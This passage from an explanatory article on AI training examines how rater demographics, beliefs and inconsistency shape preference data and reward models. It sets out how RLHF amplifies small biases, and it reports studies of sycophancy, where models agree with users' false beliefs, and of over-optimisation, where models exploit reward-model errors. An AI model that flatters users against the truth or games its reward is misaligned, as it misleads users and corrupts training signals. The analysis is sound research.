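This would explain why people outside the group did worse while the model's accuracy stayed fairly stable across groups, but it remains a hypothesis. The experiment measured only the total error, which could also have grown because one of the biases was larger. For partial evidence, the researchers compared six models before and after the later training. In a mid-sized Gemma 3 model, that training increased the average bias from about 1 percentage point to 10, while the variance of the estimates fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier value. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from this comparison how much of the added bias concerns the group and how much concerns the judgment.

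Giving models time to reason before they answered made some of them less accurate. One comment included the phrase "men are trash". Qwen3 32B, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote that non-binary people were not the comment's target and estimated that 42% of them would find it toxic, but 89% did. The model was asked how many people would object, but instead judged whether the comment met the definition of toxicity for that group. Amin and colleagues call this *criterion drift*. Carers do something similar when they are asked how a patient would answer and give their own view instead.

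In the examples the researchers studied, reasoning lowered the estimates for non-binary people. The true average was 63%, so this helped a smaller Qwen3 model, whose estimates averaged 79% without reasoning, and hurt the larger model, whose estimates averaged 61% without it. Reasoning can thus improve a score by offsetting an unrelated bias. The researchers based their explanation on a preliminary reading of the models' written reasoning, which may not show everything that influenced the final number.

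### Knowing the comment and knowing the group

A predictor can do well on this task without knowing anything about women, men or non-binary people. Most people will see a comment full of threats as toxic and a friendly one as not toxic, so a predictor who gave every group the same percentage for a given comment would be right much of the time.

Amin and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. For each comment, they compared the true difference in percentages between two groups with the difference a predictor expected. A predictor who ignores the group always expects no difference. The table shows the correlation between true and expected differences. The in-group row uses people's predictions for their own group, and the out-group row uses predictions for the other group.

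| Predictors | Women and men | Men and non-binary people |
|---|---|---|
| In-group people | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Out-group people | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.34 | – |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.07 |

None of these correlations is high. For women and men, the differences between people and the models are too small to distinguish from chance. Out-group people had the highest correlation, although their percentages were less accurate overall. They may have judged fairly well which comments divide women and men, but guessed too high or too low for a whole group. For men and non-binary people, in-group raters did significantly better than several models, but only slightly better than GPT-5.1 with little or moderate reasoning. Amin and colleagues conclude that human raters still have a real advantage for less common groups.

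Neither people nor models could predict how women and non-binary people would differ. The researchers say this is because the two groups mostly agreed. With only 15 non-binary raters per comment, chance would also hide many real differences.

A second dataset, DICES-350, shows how models' errors change with the group they answer for. Each of its chatbot conversations had been rated for safety by more than 100 people. Amin and colleagues asked 16 models to predict the ratings of college-educated people, then of college-educated women, and then of college-educated Black or Latino women. Every model's error grew each time the group narrowed. Errors were also generally larger for Black raters than for White raters.

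Small groups have fewer direct raters, so chance has a larger effect on the percentages that predictions are checked against, which makes any predictor look worse. But this can't be the whole explanation, because several models became more accurate as the group narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men and then to Gen Z men without education beyond high school. Accuracy seems to depend on how much and how accurately the models' training text covers a group, and the group's size is only a rough guide to that. The dataset contains no predictions by people, so it doesn't show whether human raters would have done better on the narrower groups.

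### An average person and an actual one

The results for models depend on what the developer wants to predict. Amin and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that look less favourable. Sun and colleagues found that describing a person's demographic background to a model did not reliably improve its predictions of that person's judgments. Orlikowski and colleagues trained models to imitate individual annotators and found that demographic information alone was not enough. Lutz and colleagues gave models personas and found that the models' answers did not consistently match those of real groups.

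These findings need not contradict the good results for averages. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 60% of women will find a comment toxic. Its best guess for any one woman, given only her gender, is "toxic", which will be wrong 40% of the time. Meister and colleagues, also cited by Amin and colleagues, found that models are more accurate when they describe the spread of opinions in a group than when they simulate it by answering as members of the group. A developer is therefore better off asking "What percentage of women would object?" than telling the model to answer as a woman.

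Even a correct average for a group can be the wrong measure to use, because it doesn't show who objects or how strongly. A chatbot's response often affects a single user, who may be in the minority.

It's also risky to generalise from toxicity to other subjects. Most people have seen thousands of rude comments, and models' training text contains many too. Amin and colleagues warn that models may do worse on political opinions, taste or cultural values, where that text may represent many groups poorly. In 2023, Weerasooriya and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to predict which comments would offend members of each political party, and its predictions agreed more with automatic filters than with people. That model is now very old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

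A developer also cannot tell from the model's answers alone whether they are accurate. A model gives nearly the same number each time, so a biased estimate looks as dependable as a correct one. Amin and colleagues could measure the errors only because people had already rated the comments, with more than 6,000 ratings from women. They recommend that developers who use models as raters keep checking them against human ratings, separately for each group.

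Some decisions need the group's participation even when a model could predict its answer perfectly. Coyne distinguishes annotators who provide evidence from annotators who have authority. A developer who wants to know how many non-binary people dislike a certain joke needs evidence, which can come from a model's accurate estimate. But if the developer has promised that non-binary people will decide whether the chatbot may tell such jokes, predicting their decision does not keep that promise. People who decide together can also hear one another's reasons, change their minds or object to the question, none of which is reflected in a percentage estimated from their earlier opinions.

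## Rater bias in the preference data behind reward models

People who study reward models often can't find out who the annotators were, whereas a clinic knows that the boy's mother filled in his questionnaire and can ask about her mood. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), a study of how reward models treat African American English, notes that outsiders can see little about who annotates most reward datasets. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), every commercial model developer in the index's first edition, in October 2023, was opaque about the labour behind its data. By May 2024, several had clarified that they used no human labour to create training data.

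### Who supplies the comparisons

More is known about open datasets. The table compares three of them, using figures from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. HH ("helpful and harmless"), which Anthropic released in 2022, is now mainly of historical interest.

| | HH (2022) | PRISM (2024) | Community Alignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
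| Shows which annotator made each choice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

HH's annotators made almost 1,500 comparisons each on average, so one person's tastes could have an untraceable influence on a lot of data. Newer pools can be much larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries or regions, with three to five people judging each sample. Two contractors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and managed the annotators.

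Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited participants for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* online in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant first answered a survey about their background, their values and how they thought a chatbot should behave. The researchers then asked them to have six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to the participant and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant could not see.

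PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so their scores are direct ratings, but a developer may use those scores to train a model for people quite unlike the participants. Kirk and colleagues matched their British and American samples to census data and recruited the rest from across world regions, but the participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them used English. *PLURAL* (2026), which describes a newer dataset covering several countries, also criticizes PRISM for a lack of diversity in values.

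Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They chose the best of four answers to prompts that either they or the researchers had written. For some of the researchers' prompts, many people judged the same answers, so those choices show how much people disagree when they compare the same text. In PRISM, by contrast, two people's scores may differ simply because they asked different questions.

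The available answers also limit what annotators can express. Before collecting the dataset, the researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers that reflected different values, and choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers favoured secular reasoning and self-expression over tradition and security, a preference shared by only 41% of the people surveyed. A religious annotator who sees four secular answers has to choose one of them, and the data doesn't record that she wanted something else.

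This limitation affects every annotator who sees the same answers, so recruiting a more diverse pool doesn't remove it. The researchers reduced the problem by telling a model to write four answers that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%.

### Beliefs and toxicity labels

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, an early study of annotators' beliefs, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people. The annotators also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a scale of racist beliefs that measured denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

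Annotators with higher scores on that scale rated the five posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and less offensive (−0.51). Those who thought hate speech was harmful gave higher ratings on both measures (0.53 and 0.45), while conservatives gave lower ratings than liberals (−0.44 and −0.37). Race mattered much less, with Black annotators rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white annotators 3.59.

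With these proportions of Black and white annotators, race accounts for about 1% of the variance in annotators' average offensiveness ratings, while racist beliefs account for about 26%. A developer who balances an annotator pool by race may therefore leave most of the variation in beliefs unchanged.

In a second study, 173 annotators rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post. Those with more racist beliefs again gave prejudiced posts lower toxicity ratings, but Sap and colleagues found no significant associations between ratings of those posts and annotators' race, gender or politics. They did find that conservatives were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. Conservative annotators in these studies were therefore not just more lenient overall. General leniency would cancel out when an annotator compared two answers, but leniency towards prejudice combined with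 strictness about dialect would not.

Sap and colleagues use "bias" both for differences in taste and for ratings that harm a group. People can reasonably differ about whether swearing is offensive, but it is harder to defend an annotator who sees no racism in a statement that someone avoids Black doctors, or who treats a dialect as toxic in itself.

### Demographic differences in ratings of chatbot answers

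In a more recent study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, and every answer had at least two raters.

Ali and colleagues report the differences as percentages, such as men rating answers "18% less toxic" than women did. These percentages come from a model for ordered categories, so they most likely describe odds rather than points on the rating scale. The last column of the table converts each one into the share of the group that would give an answer at least a certain rating if half the comparison group did.

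| Group, compared with | Quality rated | Reported difference | Share, if 50% in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | Toxic | −18% | 45% |
| Men, women | Stereotyped | −20.9% | 44% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| Black raters, white raters | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
| Black raters, white raters | Sensitive | +58% | 61% |
| Aged 51–60, aged 18–30 | Helpful | −40.6% | 37% |

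These effects are moderate, and most traits had no detectable effect on most qualities. For example, gender did not predict ratings of helpfulness, and politics did not predict ratings of toxicity. Some of the prompts came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a model without safety training wrote the answers, so differences between groups could be smaller for ordinary requests, such as help with a spreadsheet.

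People within each group disagreed a great deal. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, toxicity ratings scored 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. The figures for the racial and political groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. Ali and colleagues also report disagreement in 85.3% of cases, but they counted any difference on the five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree".

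*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), another large study, found little sign of demographic differences. Its 550 raters read short scenarios and chose the preferable of two actions, with ten raters for each scenario. Demographic groups chose actions that expressed a given trait about equally often. But these rates are averages over many scenarios. If women preferred the assertive action in half of the scenarios and men preferred it in the other half, both groups would choose assertiveness equally often while disagreeing about every scenario. Averages are also weak evidence about individual rating habits, although Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, likewise found that demographic traits explain very little of the variation in PRISM raters' offsets and slopes.

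Even modest differences between raters can change which model appears best. Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to rank 21 models by how often people preferred each one's answers. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. Some may also reflect what people in each region asked about, because one model did well on controversial topics and poorly on others.

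Kirk and colleagues then simulated small groups choosing a model for everyone. Models chosen only by American men tended to suit other Americans less well than models chosen by a representative sample. Models chosen by samples of 100 white Americans suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative samples, but suited people who weren't white less well. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of receiving an American participant's highest rating when it appeared with other models.

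### The groups that reward models agree with

If annotators' opinions influence reward models, the models' scores should match some groups' opinions more closely than others'. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. For each question, she converted a model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared these with the percentages of people in each of 60 demographic groups who chose each answer.

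How closely a reward model matched people's opinions depended mostly on the model. But the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

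This result doesn't show that Southern annotators trained the models. Three of the seven models came from OpenAssistant, so some of their similarities may reflect shared training data. The method could also favour groups whose members are divided, because a reward model that gives every answer a similar score produces nearly equal percentages, which look most like those groups' opinions. That might help explain why people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

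To trace such a preference back to annotators, researchers need to know who made each choice and which answers contained signs of a particular group. *BA-DPO* (2026), which proposes a method for adjusting such biases during training, reports that no known public dataset both identifies its annotators and contains answers marked by gender or race. Its experiments on names associated with gender and race therefore used simulated annotators.

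### Ratings that change when the answer does not

All these comparisons assume that an annotator has a preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators have none. They draw on survey research from the 1960s onwards, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and answer differently when asked again months later.

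PRISM happens to include some repeated items. One participant typed "Hello" on three occasions, received the same short greeting and offer of help each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of them, or about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. They also report that the typical annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. Both figures can be right only if a minority of consistent annotators supplied a large share of the pairs, so the 56% is not the share of unreliable ratings.

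The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. They attributed 25 to *non-attitudes*, meaning that the rater had no real preference, and 14 to preferences that raters formed on the spot from whatever seemed important. Four looked like mistakes, such as failing to notice that the model had only repeated the question. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion.

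This classification depends heavily on the researchers' view of the content. They reserved "non-attitude" for content that offers no plausible basis for a preference, so it makes sense that every inconsistent rating of generic content fell into that category. The scores for "Hello" may also have a simpler explanation. PRISM's participants rated opening answers side by side, and a participant may reasonably score the same greeting low next to a warmer one and high next to a refusal. The participant's comparisons could then be consistent even though the scores were not. Kirk and colleagues warn that slider scores are noisier than simple comparisons.

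In a second dataset, PluriHarms, annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in more technical language.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't fully average out such inconsistency, because it isn't purely random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't easily avoid it by screening applicants.

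The consistent annotators were not necessarily right. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can move far in either direction. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore remove lenient ones, whether or not their judgments are worse. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

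Consistency checks also miss annotators who understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each could still give the same ratings every time. Bunker and colleagues tested for this problem when they checked whether parents and teachers interpreted a questionnaire the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend similar tests, as well as interviews with annotators about how they understand the criteria.

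### Stress among annotators: a hypothesis

None of this evidence concerns an annotator's mood, which is the closest equivalent to the mother's depression. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stress from the work could change what annotators prefer, but their hypothesis remains untested. Annotators who label violent or abusive content may still be distressed when they later move to preference comparisons, or the comparisons themselves may include distressing material.

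The concern is a change that many annotators share. Suppose annotators normally choose the more comforting of two answers half the time, but choose it 80% of the time when under strain. If a fifth of the labels come from strained annotators, the comforting answer wins

$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 56\%$$

of comparisons. Collecting more labels under the same working conditions gives a more precise estimate of 56%, not of 50%. If strain instead pushed different annotators' choices in opposite directions, its effects could largely cancel out.

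Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out five predictions, effect-size thresholds for an initial audit, and a plan for a pilot study of publicly available models. One possible sign they want to measure is strong emotional validation before any advice. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown this measure to be reliable, and that testing some of their predictions requires data only companies have.

A model's comforting answers would be weak evidence that distressed annotators had biased its training, because calm annotators may also like such answers. A stronger test would randomly assign annotators to label either disturbing or neutral material before they compare ordinary answers. Existing datasets can't replace that experiment because, although they sometimes include timestamps and annotator identities, they usually don't record what the annotator saw earlier, how long they had worked or whether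 they had taken a break. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderators, and less is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

### Parents and carers compared with annotators

The table compares typical ratings by parents and carers with typical preference data. Individual studies and datasets can differ.

| | Parents and carers | Preference data |
|---|---|---|
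| What is being measured | A person's state, behaviour or quality of life | Which answer is better, by the annotator's taste, another person's or a company's rules |
| Relation of rater to affected person | Usually a relative, or a professional who knows the person | Usually a stranger; sometimes the user |
| Absolute score or comparison | Usually a score | Usually a comparison; PRISM also has scores |
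| Crossed or nested | Mostly nested, sometimes with a second informant | Often one annotator per prompt; partly crossed in Community Alignment |
| Rater traits recorded | Often mental health or burden in research studies | Often none; demographics in PRISM and Community Alignment, and stated values in PRISM |
| Could a direct rating exist? | Often, but not for infants or in late dementia | Usually for users; harder for third persons |
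| Are errors shared? | Partly, when raters see the same outward signs | Probably, when annotators share instructions, working conditions and a choice of answers |

In both settings, the rater's traits can affect the rating. Del Bono and colleagues could estimate how much a mother's mental health affected her answers because the survey included questions about it and teachers rated the same children. But no statistical method can recover how the annotators' beliefs influenced the labels in a dataset like HH, which doesn't show who made each choice.

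Agreement can also mislead in both settings, since annotators, like carers, may all make the same mistake, such as preferring an answer that sounds confident but is wrong. Discarding disagreement can make the problem worse. *HelpSteer3-Preference* kept the three most similar judgments of each sample and excluded the sample from reward-model training if even these differed by more than two points, on the grounds that the task was too subjective or annotators had missed something important. This probably removes careless judgments of programming questions, but on religion or politics it may remove the very cases where people have good reason to differ, making people look more unanimous than they are.

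The analogy with the clinic fails when the annotators are the people whose preferences the developer wants to know. An answer's popularity depends on whom the developer asks, whereas the boy's unhappiness is the same whichever adult fills in the form. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men call an answer toxic. Many of these annotators must have misapplied the definition of toxicity if the company has a precise one, but they may all be right if the company wants to know what the public thinks. In a population that is half women, the correct figure is 55%. A pool that is 80% men would give 52%, even though no annotator made a mistake.

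Coyne argues that when annotators serve as a sample of public opinion, a developer should record the percentage on each side instead of a majority vote. He also recommends splitting annotation into separate questions so that, for example, experts can judge whether medical advice is accurate while a representative sample judges whether its tone is offensive.

Developers can usually ask users for direct ratings, but it is harder to ask other people whom the answers affect. If a woman asks a chatbot about getting her father to stop driving, he may never see the answer. An annotator who rates it on his behalf knows only what the prompt says about him, which is less than his daughter or a carer would know.

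## How rater error passes into the reward model and the trained model

Suppose an annotator compares two answers to the woman who wants her father to stop driving. Answer A opens with a paragraph of sympathy, while answer B goes straight to how to arrange a driving assessment. The annotator's offset cancels, as in any comparison by a single rater, but a taste for sympathy does not. Let $f_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ opens with sympathy and 0 if it doesn't, and let $t_j$ be how many points the annotator adds for sympathy beyond what it is worth to the woman. With $a_j$ as the rater slope and $\theta_i$ as how good the answer really is for her, the difference between the annotator's two private ratings, leaving chance aside, is

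$$y_{Aj} - y_{Bj} = a_j(\theta_A - \theta_B) + t_j(f_A - f_B)$$

The taste for sympathy remains because only A opens with it. Suppose both answers are worth 5 points, the slope is 1 and the taste adds 0.3 to A's rating. A generous annotator with an offset of +2 rates them 7.3 and 7, and a strict one with an offset of −1 rates them 4.3 and 4. Both favour A by 0.3, which gives a 57% chance of choosing A under the Bradley–Terry model. If both answers opened with sympathy, the taste would cancel too.

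Offsets would matter again if the strict annotator scored A and the generous one scored B, so a developer who trains on absolute scores, such as PRISM's slider positions, still has to deal with them.

The slope doesn't cancel. A positive slope can't reverse a preference on its own, but it can together with a taste. Suppose B is really better by 0.4 and the annotator has a taste of 0.3 for A. With a slope of 1, the annotator still favours B by 0.1. With a slope of 0.5, the annotator notices only half the real difference and favours A by 0.1.

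If annotators prefer sympathetic answers a little too often across thousands of comparisons, fitting the reward model to those comparisons raises its scores for sympathetic openings in general, including in answers that no annotator has seen.

### The same opinions in a different pool

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people. Suppose 70% of annotators have never cared for a parent with dementia, and 60% of them prefer A. The other 30% have, and only 10% of them prefer A. A's share of the votes is

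$$0.7 \times 60\% + 0.3 \times 10\% = 45\%$$

so B wins. If the pool is 90% non-carers and 10% carers, A gets 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55% and wins. Nobody has changed their mind. The result flips when non-carers make up more than 80% of the pool, and the fitted gap moves from 0.2 in B's favour to 0.2 in A's. If the developer wants to serve people in the woman's position, both figures are badly wrong, because 90% of carers prefer B.

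Whether an annotator has been a carer is "hidden context", the term Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use in *Distributional Preference Learning* for anything that affects the choices but isn't an input to the reward model. They found that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory, if the comparisons are unlimited and spread evenly over all pairs of answers. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the answers it competes with.

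As a result, the reward model can score B above A even when most annotators prefer A. Suppose 55% of annotators rank A first, B second and a third answer, C, last. The other 45% rank B first, C second and A last. A gets 55% of the votes against each of the other answers, so its average is 55%. B gets 45% against A but 100% against C, so its average is 72.5% and the reward model scores it higher. If the developers had left out C, A would have scored higher than B.

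The majority could restore A's lead by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's average to 45%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Votes also don't measure how much an answer matters to each person. In an example from the same paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. To use invented numbers, suppose the information makes the chatbot 1 point less useful to each of the 80% of students who are well off and 20 points more useful to each of the other 20%. The average student gains 3.2 points, but 80% of the votes go against the information. If poorer students gained only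 2 points each, the average student would lose 0.4 points, but the votes would be the same.

Since the two cases produce identical data, no fitting method can distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when hidden context affects the choices, even unlimited comparisons can't guarantee the right ranking by average usefulness. Comparisons do recover that ranking if people's departures from the average are independent from answer to answer and have the same distribution for every answer. Grant information breaks this condition because its usefulness varies much more from student to student than that of, say, advice on essay deadlines. Average usefulness isn't always a better goal, though, because it gives extra weight to people with extreme preferences, which the researchers note could be dangerous.

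The instructions given to annotators can also be hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH comparisons in which annotators had chosen the more helpful answer in one half and the less harmful answer in the other. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers.

| Training comparisons | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Matched annotators' choice of the more helpful answer |
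|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scored the harmful answer higher for a quarter of these prompts. This could happen even if the annotators made no mistakes, because the two groups had answered different questions and the reward model's input didn't include which question each rating answered.

### How 57% becomes 95%

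So far the errors have stayed about as large as they were in the votes. The next step can make them much larger. Developers train the language model to get high scores, minus a penalty for leaving its starting version. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training, they maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

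The first sum is the average reward. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from the original model. Here $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence and is unrelated to the regression effect in earlier formulas.

At the best solution, shifting a little probability from B to A can't bring any gain, so

$$r_A - \beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} = r_B - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}$$

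The same holds for every pair of answers. Rearranging gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

so training multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. A small $\beta$ turns a small gap into a large factor.

Suppose the people who ask about a parent's driving favour B by 0.2, which means 55% of them would choose it. The annotators' taste for sympathy adds 0.5 to their score for A, so they favour A by 0.3 and choose it 57% of the time. The starting model writes A and B equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training on the annotators' scores multiplies A's odds by $e^3$, or about 20, so the model writes A about 95% of the time. Training on the affected people's scores would instead multiply B's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the model would write B about 88% of the time.

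The table shows how often the model writes A with different penalties.

| $\beta$ | Trained on annotators' scores | Trained on affected people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 45% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 12% |
| 0.03 | over 99.9% | 0.1% |

The example assumes that the reward model reproduces the annotators' gap exactly, that both groups' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that A and B are the only possible answers, and that training reaches the optimum. If other answers are possible, the formula still gives the odds of A against B. The assumption about reaching the optimum is the least realistic, because training usually stops early. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, used a penalty of only 0.0001. With that penalty, a gap of 0.3 would make A practically certain at the optimum. The formula shows the direction in which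 training pushes the model, but not necessarily how far the model moves.

The same arithmetic makes the composition of the rater pool more important. If 70% of raters are non-carers, the fitted gap is 0.2 in B's favour, and a model trained with $\beta = 0.1$ would write A 12% of the time. If 90% are non-carers, it would write A 88% of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply similar reasoning to their untested hypothesis about stressed annotators. If stress raises the preference for some kind of answer from 50% to 53%, the fitted gap grows by about 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that gave that kind of answer half the time before training would then give it 77% of the time.

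The starting model matters too. If it writes A only 1% of the time, the factor of 20 raises that to just 17%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that the starting model's biases therefore remain after training even when the reward model is perfect. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model reproduces the reward model's split between two answers if the starting model gives them equal probability, as in the first row of the table, but starting models rarely do. When Xiao and colleagues drew random pairs of answers from two small models, one answer was often far more likely than the other, perhaps because a longer text is less probable than a short one. In the extreme case, which they call *preference collapse*, the trained model practically never expresses the minority's preference.

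They propose a different penalty, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers. In theory, the model's answers then match the reward model's split exactly. In their experiments, a practical version reduced the mismatch by 29% to 41%. The penalty addresses amplification but not rater error, because a model that reproduces the annotators' split still writes A 57% of the time when the affected people would want 45%.

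### A worked-out case: agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the most complete account of how one rater bias passes through the whole pipeline. They start from a prompt in which the user believes something false. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, the rest being corrections. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among the corrections. (In the paper, $\beta$ stands for the inverse of the penalty used here.) Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

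$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model nearly always agrees or nearly always corrects, so training has little effect on a model that is confident about the facts.

With a strong penalty, the outcome depends on whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward, but with a weak one, a few high-scoring answers can determine it. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −0.2 and the other 10% score +0.5. The average agreeing answer scores −0.13, which is worse than a correction, so a developer who checked only average scores would expect sycophancy to fall. If half of the starting model's answers agree, training with $\beta = 1$ does lower the share, to 47%. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 94%, because the model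 learns to write the rare answers that score 0.5.

Shapira and colleagues then trace the rewards back to the annotators' choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can create a gap in average reward between the two. For each such pair, they compute the log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing answer, then average over all the pairs. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers have the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive.

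Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of being chosen. If annotators choose the agreeing answer 57% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 5% of the time in the tenth, agreeing answers win about 52% of all votes. But their average log-odds is slightly negative (−0.04), because the large loss in the tenth pair outweighs the small margins in the other nine. Under a strong penalty, sycophancy would then go down.

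Annotators may prefer agreement to the truth because they find it kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. Or they may share the user's misconception and choose the answer they believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the second cause is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If they are right, asking users for direct ratings could make models more sycophantic than asking strangers.

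They tested whether public reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge a first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest, a method called *best-of-N*. Choosing among more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less common on the rest.

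This is good evidence for the second half of the theory, that rewards shape behaviour. It's weaker evidence for the first half, that annotators' preferences shape rewards. The experiment began with finished reward models, so it doesn't show that those preferences caused the gaps. A reward model that can't distinguish a true correction from a false one might favour agreement for other reasons.

### Optimising a reward model too hard

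Even if every annotator judged perfectly, the reward model would make mistakes, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons. The language model can then learn to produce answers that score well because of those mistakes. This is called *over-optimisation*, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls.

Researchers can't easily measure true quality with people, so they usually simulate it. They replace the annotators with a large reward model, called the gold model, and train a smaller reward model on the comparisons it labels. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as the language model's KL divergence from its starting version grew, its gold score first rose with the square root of that divergence and later declined. They couldn't find an equally clear rule for the amount of data.

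Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a scaling law for how much selection with a reward model can improve answers, given the amount of data the reward model was trained on. They had a gold model with 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then used best-of-N selection with up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score that any amount of selection achieved for each number of comparisons $M$. This peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and would rise by only 9% with another tenfold increase. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Their theory also implies that developers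 should let the model move further from its starting point only as $\log M$ grows.

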